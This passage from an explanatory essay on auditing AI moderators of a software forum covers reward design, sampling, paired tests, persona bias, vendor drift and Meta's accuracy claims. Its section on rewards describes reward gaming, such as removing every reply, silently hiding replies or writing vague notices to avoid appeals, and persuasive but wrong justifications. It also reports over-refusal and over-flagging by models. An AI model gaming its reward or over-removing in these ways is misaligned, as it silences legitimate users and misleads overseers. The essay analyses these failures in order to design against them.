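Llama Guard's training used a fixed list of harms, which may explain why a new policy helped it only partly. Shieldstral is supposed to adapt to different policies, yet it flagged a third of ordinary posts, and 93% of those flags were wrong. The best model in the study, Gemini 3.5, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. These figures are rough because fewer than 3% of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe, so a difference of 0.09 in recall could come from two or three posts. The false-alarm counts are more reliable because they are much larger. The models also saw each post without its thread.

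The test doesn't cover every policy-reading model, and others, such as the small one from Chakrabarti and colleagues, may do better. But the company shouldn't choose a model just because it is called a "guard" model or advertised as supporting custom policies.

A model can use past decisions to supplement written rules without retraining. When Mazzoni and Failla added similar earlier cases to the full rules, Jev's accuracy in picking the exact outcome rose from 53% to 65% in six large Reddit communities, and from 48% to 54% on the wider *PluRule* test. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that adapts to a new policy solely by updating its library of cases. If B were removed by mistake, the company could correct its entry the same day, and the system would immediately use the correction when judging similar replies.

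The library may also reproduce past inconsistency or bias, as Mazzoni and Failla warn, though people can at least see which cases the model used. When Majumdar and colleagues showed models the moderated posts most similar to the one under review, the models began to label too many posts rude. The safe examples were general ones from news organisations, charities and similar accounts, so the models were given close matches for violations but probably not for legitimate posts. A library for the software forum should return a violation such as "Whoever made the cost table is an idiot" together with a similar legitimate reply, such as "The cost table contradicts itself. Fix it."

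Examples also cost money because they slow the model down. Giving Gemma 4 ten examples for every label made it about six times slower than giving it the full written policy, mostly because of the pictures in the examples. A text-only forum with five examples would pay much less.

For a forum of this size, a general model with a detailed policy and a small library of checked pairs seems the best place to start. Fine-tuning makes sense later, if the forum has thousands of carefully labelled replies and the general model is too slow. Fine-tuning may not need many real violations, which would help a forum where abuse is rare. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) reports that a policy model trained on no real violating examples had an F1 score on violations within 0.2% of one trained on the full data. That result comes from a large platform's videos and images, so it may not carry over to arguments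 about a price table.

### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

Some developers train a model further with reinforcement learning. The model judges many replies, a program scores each judgment, and training makes high-scoring judgments more likely. This score, called the reward, determines what the model learns, even where it conflicts with the written policy.

Suppose the program deducts a point for each missed violation and nothing for wrongful removals. The expected deduction for leaving a reply up is then the probability that it breaks a rule, and the deduction for removing it is zero. Because that probability is never quite zero, the model scores best by removing every reply, including legitimate ones such as "Can I export my files before the plan ends?"

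If a reward counts only missed violations, a model can earn a perfect score while wrongly flagging many harmless sentences. Mazzoni and Failla's results for Laya are an example, whether or not Laya was trained with such a reward. Given Facebook's hate-speech rules, Laya caught every violation in a test of 3,302 sentences, but it also wrongly flagged about 1,340 harmless ones, so its overall accuracy was only 59%.

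Counting complaints is worse, because it rewards the model for pleasing the largest group. A dozen loyal customers might report A if it stays up, but only its writer is likely to object if it is removed. So the model learns to remove A and to leave up the remark about freeloaders that forty people liked. Adding appeals to the count doesn't solve this, because a model that writes its own notices could reduce appeals by making the notices vague, or nearly eliminate them by hiding replies without telling their writers.

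The reward should instead be based on replies that annotators have labelled under the rules, including a random sample that nobody reported or appealed. It should penalize both kinds of mistake. With the values used earlier for insults, the model would lose four points for a wrongful removal, one point for a missed insult and 0.3 for referring a reply to a person. Without a penalty for referrals, the model would learn to refer everything.

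Scoring training pairs together also prevents a model from earning points by treating every reply the same way. A model that removes every reply judges half of the replies in the table of pairs correctly, and so does a model that removes none. If the program gives a point only when the model gets both members of a pair right, keeping the blunt complaint and removing the blunt insult, both strategies score zero. A model that guesses at random earns a quarter of the points on average.

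The program should also check the model's reason for its verdict. GPT-5.2's verdict on the Santa Monica comment would have earned full marks from a program that checked only whether the comment should come down. The model should have to name the right rule and quote the words that broke it, and the program can compare both with the annotators' labels. It shouldn't reward an explanation for sounding convincing, because the model could learn to write a convincing case for removing A.

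Rewards can cause trouble even when the model being rewarded doesn't make the final judgment. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, one model writes a text summary of each item and another applies the policy to the summary. The summariser is rewarded when the policy model's verdict matches the label. This should encourage useful summaries, which people can also read. But if the labels come from moderators who removed complaints, the summariser could get more reward by describing B as "an angry attack on the pricing team", which would lead even a fair policy model to remove it. On a text forum, the company can avoid this risk by also giving the policy model the original reply.

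## Auditing the moderator for wrongful removals

A model can do well on its training pairs and still remove too many real complaints. To find out, the company has to check the model's decisions on its own forum:

1. Draw random samples of the replies the model removed and of those it left up.
2. Have people with differing views judge each reply without seeing the model's verdict.
3. Calculate error rates for each kind of reply and for each side of the argument.
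4. Run *paired tests*, which change one feature of a reply, such as the side it takes, and compare the model's decisions.
5. Repeat the audit after every change to the model or the rules.
6. Publish the results.

A company in a hurry will probably skip the third step because it already has an overall error rate. On the invented forum of 10,000 replies, the filter wrongly removed 5% of the legitimate ones. Suppose this time that a tenth of the legitimate replies are unwelcome and that the filter removes 20% of those.

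| Legitimate replies | Number | Wrongly removed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome | 970 | 194 | 20% |
| Welcome | 8,730 | 291 | 3.3% |
| All | 9,700 | 485 | 5% |

Unwelcome replies make up 10% of the legitimate replies but 40% of the wrongful removals. The company could truthfully report a 5% error rate even though the moderator is six times as likely to remove a legitimate reply if it is unwelcome.

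### Drawing the samples

Auditors can check a sample of removed replies to see how many of the removals were wrong. To learn what share of legitimate complaints the model removes, they also need to know how many it left up.

The filter removed 755 replies and left up 9,245. Suppose the auditors draw 200 of the first group and 400 of the second. They should find about 51 legitimate but unwelcome replies among the removed ones and 34 among the others. It would be easy to conclude that the filter removes 51 out of 85, or 60%, but that is three times the true rate, because the auditors sampled a much larger share of the removed replies. Each removed reply in the sample represents about 3.8 replies on the forum, and each retained one about 23.1. The corrected estimate is

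(51 × 3.8) ÷ (51 × 3.8 + 34 × 23.1) ≈ 20%.

The first group should include every reply that readers couldn't see, such as those the forum had silently hidden or held in a queue for more than a day. Otherwise, a company could pass its audit by never deciding on complaints. Appeals can't replace a random sample because many people whose replies are wrongly removed never appeal.

The retained sample is much less useful for counting missed violations. The filter missed only 30, so a random sample of 400 retained replies would contain one or two. The auditors could add some high-scoring retained replies and adjust the weights.

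### Judging the replies

The auditors should mix the two samples and show the judges each reply in its thread, without votes or removal markers. The judges then decide which rule, if any, the reply breaks and quote the words that break it.

People tend to find more violations in opinions they dislike, so each reply should go to one judge who supports the new prices and one who opposes them, with a third to settle disagreements. The company should publish the first two judges' results separately. If supporters think that 10% of the removed complaints were legitimate and opponents think that 60% were, a combined figure would hide this disagreement, which is the most important finding. At a minute per reply, two people judging 600 replies would need 20 hours in total.

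A language model would be cheaper, but it could make the same mistakes as the moderator and count them as correct decisions. This may become a problem on large platforms too, since Meta announced in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to help measure how common violations are.

### How many replies an audit needs

Suppose the audit finds that the model wrongly removed four of 20 complaints and two of 20 compliments. The rates are 20% and 10%, but the difference could easily be chance. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates and *p̄* is their average, the number of legitimate replies needed from each side is

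*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For 20% and 10%, this gives 199. An audit of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power) and, if there were no difference, a 5% chance of a false alarm (its significance level).

The larger the gap, the fewer replies are needed. About 58 from each group would be enough to detect the difference between 20% and 3.3% in the table above, but detecting a difference between 12% and 10% would take about 3,840 from each. The forum has only 970 unwelcome legitimate replies, so an audit can detect a serious bias there but not a slight one. The formula assumes a simple random sample from each group, and weighted samples like the one above usually need to be larger.

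Finding 199 unwelcome legitimate replies in a simple random sample would mean reading about 2,050 replies. The company can save time by having a language model sort replies into complaints, compliments and everything else, then sampling from each pile. The auditors should look carefully at the third pile, because the model may not label C as a complaint.

Auditors should also choose the main comparison in advance, because if they make twenty comparisons at the 5% significance level, they can expect about one false alarm even if the model treats everyone alike.

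### Unequal removals

A model may wrongly remove more complaints than compliments because complaints are often harsher, even if it doesn't favour a side. For example, it might wrongly remove 30% of harsh legitimate replies and 5% of mild ones, whichever side they take.

| | Harsh | Mild | Wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 400 | 400 | 140 of 800 (17.5%) |
| Compliments | 20 | 180 | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |

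Complaints are removed more than twice as often because more of them are harsh. The model still needs fixing, since the forum has no rule about tone. The company should fix it using examples of harsh but legitimate replies from both sides.

Equal removal counts don't rule out bias. Suppose critics and supporters each post 1,000 replies, and the model removes 100 from each side. If 50 of the critics' replies and 150 of the supporters' broke the rules, the model wrongly removed at least 50 of the critics' replies and missed at least 50 of the supporters' violations. Auditors can't detect this from the removal totals, so they have to read the replies.

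### Paired tests

Real complaints and compliments differ in many ways at once. In a paired test, the company can keep the tone and grammar almost the same and change only the side:

| Against the new prices | For the new prices |
|---|---|
| "This is a mistake. Reverse it." | "This is the right decision. Keep it." |
| "The pricing plan is garbage and the cost table contradicts itself." | "The old pricing plan was garbage and its cost table contradicted itself." |
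| "Free plan go, then the small ones sit outside the door." | "Free plan go, then the long queue for help get short." |

Suppose the company runs 200 such pairs. The model treats both replies alike in 178 of them, removes only the complaint in 18 and removes only the compliment in 4. If it favoured neither kind of reply, the 22 unequal pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 4 would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

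Paired tests can't show how many real members have lost replies, because the company wrote the examples. They work best alongside the random samples.

The same method can test whether the speaker's identity affects the model's verdict. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added explicit or implicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity to the same text and counted how often four language models changed their verdicts on hate speech. Some verdicts changed, and the rate depended on the model's size, the ethnicity and the kind of sign. Giving a model more information about the writer can make it treat them worse. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that mentioning dialect in the prompt made models more likely to give tweets in African American English labels such as "hate" or "abuse".

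### Political personas

Operators often begin a model's instructions by giving it a role, or persona, such as "You are a loyal member of our community team." In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested whether political personas affect a model's decisions. They had six open models answer a political questionnaire while playing personas from a set of 200,000 descriptions. For each model, they selected 400 personas with extreme answers and had the model play them while judging hateful and harmless content.

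Giving a model a role hardly changed its average accuracy on text. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 80.8% without a role and 81.3% with one. But the share of statements that Llama-3.1-70B classified as hateful ranged from 31.5% in authoritarian right-wing roles to 36.7% in libertarian left-wing ones.

The difference was larger for 688 Reddit posts that earlier labellers had marked as hateful towards political groups. The table shows the share that Llama-3.1-70B flagged.

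| Target of the hateful post | Left-wing roles | Right-wing roles |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |

The model was better at spotting abuse aimed at its assigned side. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern, while a smaller Llama model flagged more posts in left-wing roles whoever the target was. Every post in this set was hateful, so these differences are in missed violations. On the company's forum, a model playing a loyal employee might remove insults to Priya but miss the remark about freeloaders. The study didn't test corporate roles, so this is only a guess.

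The effect may also be weaker in mainstream models. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) found that models with more safety training were harder to influence with political personas than "uncensored" ones, and more accurate (69.0% compared with 64.1%). But all the models were overconfident, so a model's assurance that it is being fair is weak evidence that it is. The company can run its paired tests with and without the role, and remove the role if the results differ.

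### Different systems, different verdicts

A company that changes vendors may start removing different replies even if it keeps the same rules. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including general language models, Perspective and two *moderation endpoints*. These endpoints are ready-made classifiers that OpenAI and Mistral offer to other businesses. Fasching and Lelkes used templates to generate more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups. Most applied the same hateful phrases to each group, and the rest were neutral or positive.

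Average scores for the same abuse of "woke people" ranged from 0.42 on OpenAI's endpoint to 0.94 on Mistral's. For abuse of Christians, they ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. But OpenAI's endpoint seemed to flag anything above about 0.40, while Mistral's threshold was about 0.63, so a score of 0.5 would lead to opposite decisions. Auditors should therefore compare decisions rather than scores.

Even a single model could treat groups inconsistently. The general language models gave each sentence a score and a separate yes-or-no verdict, and the score at which the verdict changed from "no" to "yes" varied by group. For Mistral Large, that score was about 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians.

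The positive sentences are the best evidence on wrongful removals. Most systems gave those without slurs average scores below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them about 0.02. A system that reacts this strongly to a group's name might also remove a post by someone describing how they left the group.

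Some differences between groups may be justified. Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech as attacks based on protected characteristics such as race and religion, so systems may be right to give lower scores to abuse of animal-rights activists. All seven systems are now old, and the prompts didn't define hate speech. A forum's written rules would probably bring the verdicts closer together.

The study also can't show which system is right when they disagree. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers are now comparing the systems' results with human perceptions. The software company should make the same comparison on its own replies before it changes vendors.

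### Changes over time

A hosted model can also change without the company doing anything. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI and DeepSeek models every week or two during the summer of 2025. They asked the models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues, counted the refusals, and also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

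Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but they were much higher for some subjects. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on subjects sensitive in China. In late August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% within two weeks. In early September, GPT-5's rate for abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change. The researchers note that Gaza and a Texas abortion bill were in the news at the time, but say they can only speculate about the cause.

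The rise in GPT-5's abortion refusals came from just two pages. GPT-4.1 had also begun refusing more abortion pages. Because language models can respond differently to the same request, the researchers ran some pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It never repeated the page on abortion as asked, and it always repeated an unrelated page on skilled workers. It refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page before. The researchers conclude that refusals probably increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain because they had no similar set of 100 runs from before the change.

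Refusing to repeat a page also differs from removing someone's reply. The moderation endpoint is a closer comparison. Its results stayed the same throughout the study, but it flagged some harmless text for violence, including an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

The company should keep a fixed set of replies with agreed labels and run each one through the model several times a week. If the vendor allows it, the company should stay on one version of the model until it has tested the next. Each full audit still needs fresh replies, because the company may have adjusted the model until it judged the old ones correctly.

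Judges can also change how they label replies. Meta reported that nudity on Instagram appeared to rise in late 2025 because changes to reviewer training and procedures affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Including some old replies in each new audit would help the company tell whether the model or its judges had changed.

### Replies that critics never post

An audit of removals can't detect complaints that members decided not to post. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, use an economic model to show how members could stay silent even under neutral rules. In the model, users belong to two camps of unequal size, each with some toxic members. The moderator removes a share of the toxic posts from both camps and never removes a polite one.

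Readers dislike toxic posts and posts from the other camp. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about the author's camp rather than the post's toxicity. People are more likely to post when they expect likes and less likely when they expect dislikes. With fewer toxic posts competing for attention, each polite post reaches more readers, so its author gets more likes and more dislikes.

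If a dislike hurts a writer as much as a like pleases them, the average reaction from each extra reader of a polite post works out as

*r* = ¼ − α*o*,

where *o* is the share of readers in the other camp. Suppose 80% of members support the new prices and α is 0.6. For a polite critic, *r* is 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.23, so a larger audience is discouraging. For a polite supporter, it is 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.13. Stricter removal of toxic posts therefore leads supporters to post more and critics to post less. If α were below about 0.31, both camps would post more.

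Bao and Liu offer this as another explanation for results that people often blame on biased moderators. Their result is theoretical, and they don't test it on real posts. They also assume that toxicity is a fixed trait, although the studies of Reddit suggest that removals teach some people to behave better. Zhao and colleagues surveyed political communities and found that people who felt outnumbered often stayed silent, but they didn't show that moderation was the cause.

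Bao and Liu recommend that platforms audit moderation for fairness between groups as well as accuracy. This is good advice, but in their model an audit of removals would find no mistakes, because every removed post was toxic. To detect critics who stay silent, the company would have to count how many different members post complaints and compliments each month, and compare the totals with a private survey of customers. If fewer members post complaints while just as many customers say in the survey they dislike the prices, critics may be keeping quiet.

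In the model, readers in both camps benefit from seeing fewer toxic posts, so it doesn't justify leaving insults up. Bao and Liu expect that moderating hostile reactions would weaken the effect but not eliminate it. This is another reason for the company's forum to remove the remark about freeloaders.

### Publishing the results

The company should publish the error rate for each side and its uncertainty. For example, it could report that the model wrongly removed 20% of legitimate complaints (probably between 14% and 26%) and 10% of legitimate compliments (6% to 14%), based on 199 replies from each side. It should also state the model version, how it chose the replies, how often the judges disagreed and what it has changed since the last audit. Members need these figures to check any claim that the moderator is fair, even though critics will quote the bad ones.

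### Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes

In November, Meta told the *Guardian* that in its latest tests, its newer AI systems made on average "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations. In the statement, which Dupré quotes, Meta doesn't explain how it counted mistakes, which languages and rules the tests covered or who decided the right answers. The improvement may also be modest. If people made 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the AI would make 87.

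Meta didn't explain how it had calculated that its US mistakes halved in early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta's *Precision* (2025) has since described how the company estimates the share of its removals that were correct. People label random samples of removed content, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements, and Meta calculates a 95% range for the estimate.

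This is a sensible way to measure precision, but it covers only the first half of the audit. The samples contain no posts that Meta left up, so they can't show how often it removes legitimate criticism. Meta also doesn't break the results down by viewpoint. Reviewers who know that every post in the sample was removed also know the original verdict. It isn't clear whether the 13% figure comes from the same method.

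The error rate also depends heavily on the denominator. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), mistaken removals made up about one in ten of all removals but fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts.

According to Meta, precision on Instagram rose from just over 87% in that report to about 92% at the end of the first half of 2026. But the published figures don't separate the new AI systems' decisions from those of human reviewers.

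The detailed results Meta reported in March cover scams, impersonation, account theft and sexual solicitation. In one test, the AI found twice as much solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. But recognising a fake celebrity account is very different from telling B from D.

The employees who complained to the *Guardian* about the AI's mistakes also said that wrongly removed posts are now harder to restore and that some moderation teams have only half their former staff. The employees quoted gave no error rates, and some may fear for their jobs, but their account could be true even if Meta's figure is correct. Suppose the AI reduces mistakes about scams and spam but makes more mistakes about political criticism:

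| Type of post | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, spam and similar | 900 | 720 |
| Political criticism | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

The total falls by 13%, while mistakes about political criticism rise by half.

Meta also told the *Guardian* that everyone is subject to the same rules and that claims of political enforcement are "baseless". But having the same rules for everyone doesn't guarantee that the AI applies them equally. To test whether it does, Meta would need to randomly sample removed and retained posts that criticise or support governments, parties and companies, including Meta. It would give the same posts to the AI and to its human reviewers, and compare both sets of decisions with labels from people of differing politics who haven't seen either verdict. To detect a difference between error rates of 20% and 10%, it would need at least 199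 legitimate posts from each side in every language it tested.

Outsiders can't draw this sample, because they can't see the removed posts. Meta could give independent researchers confidential access. It could also publish a full set of paired tests straight away, since invented posts don't expose anyone's private information.
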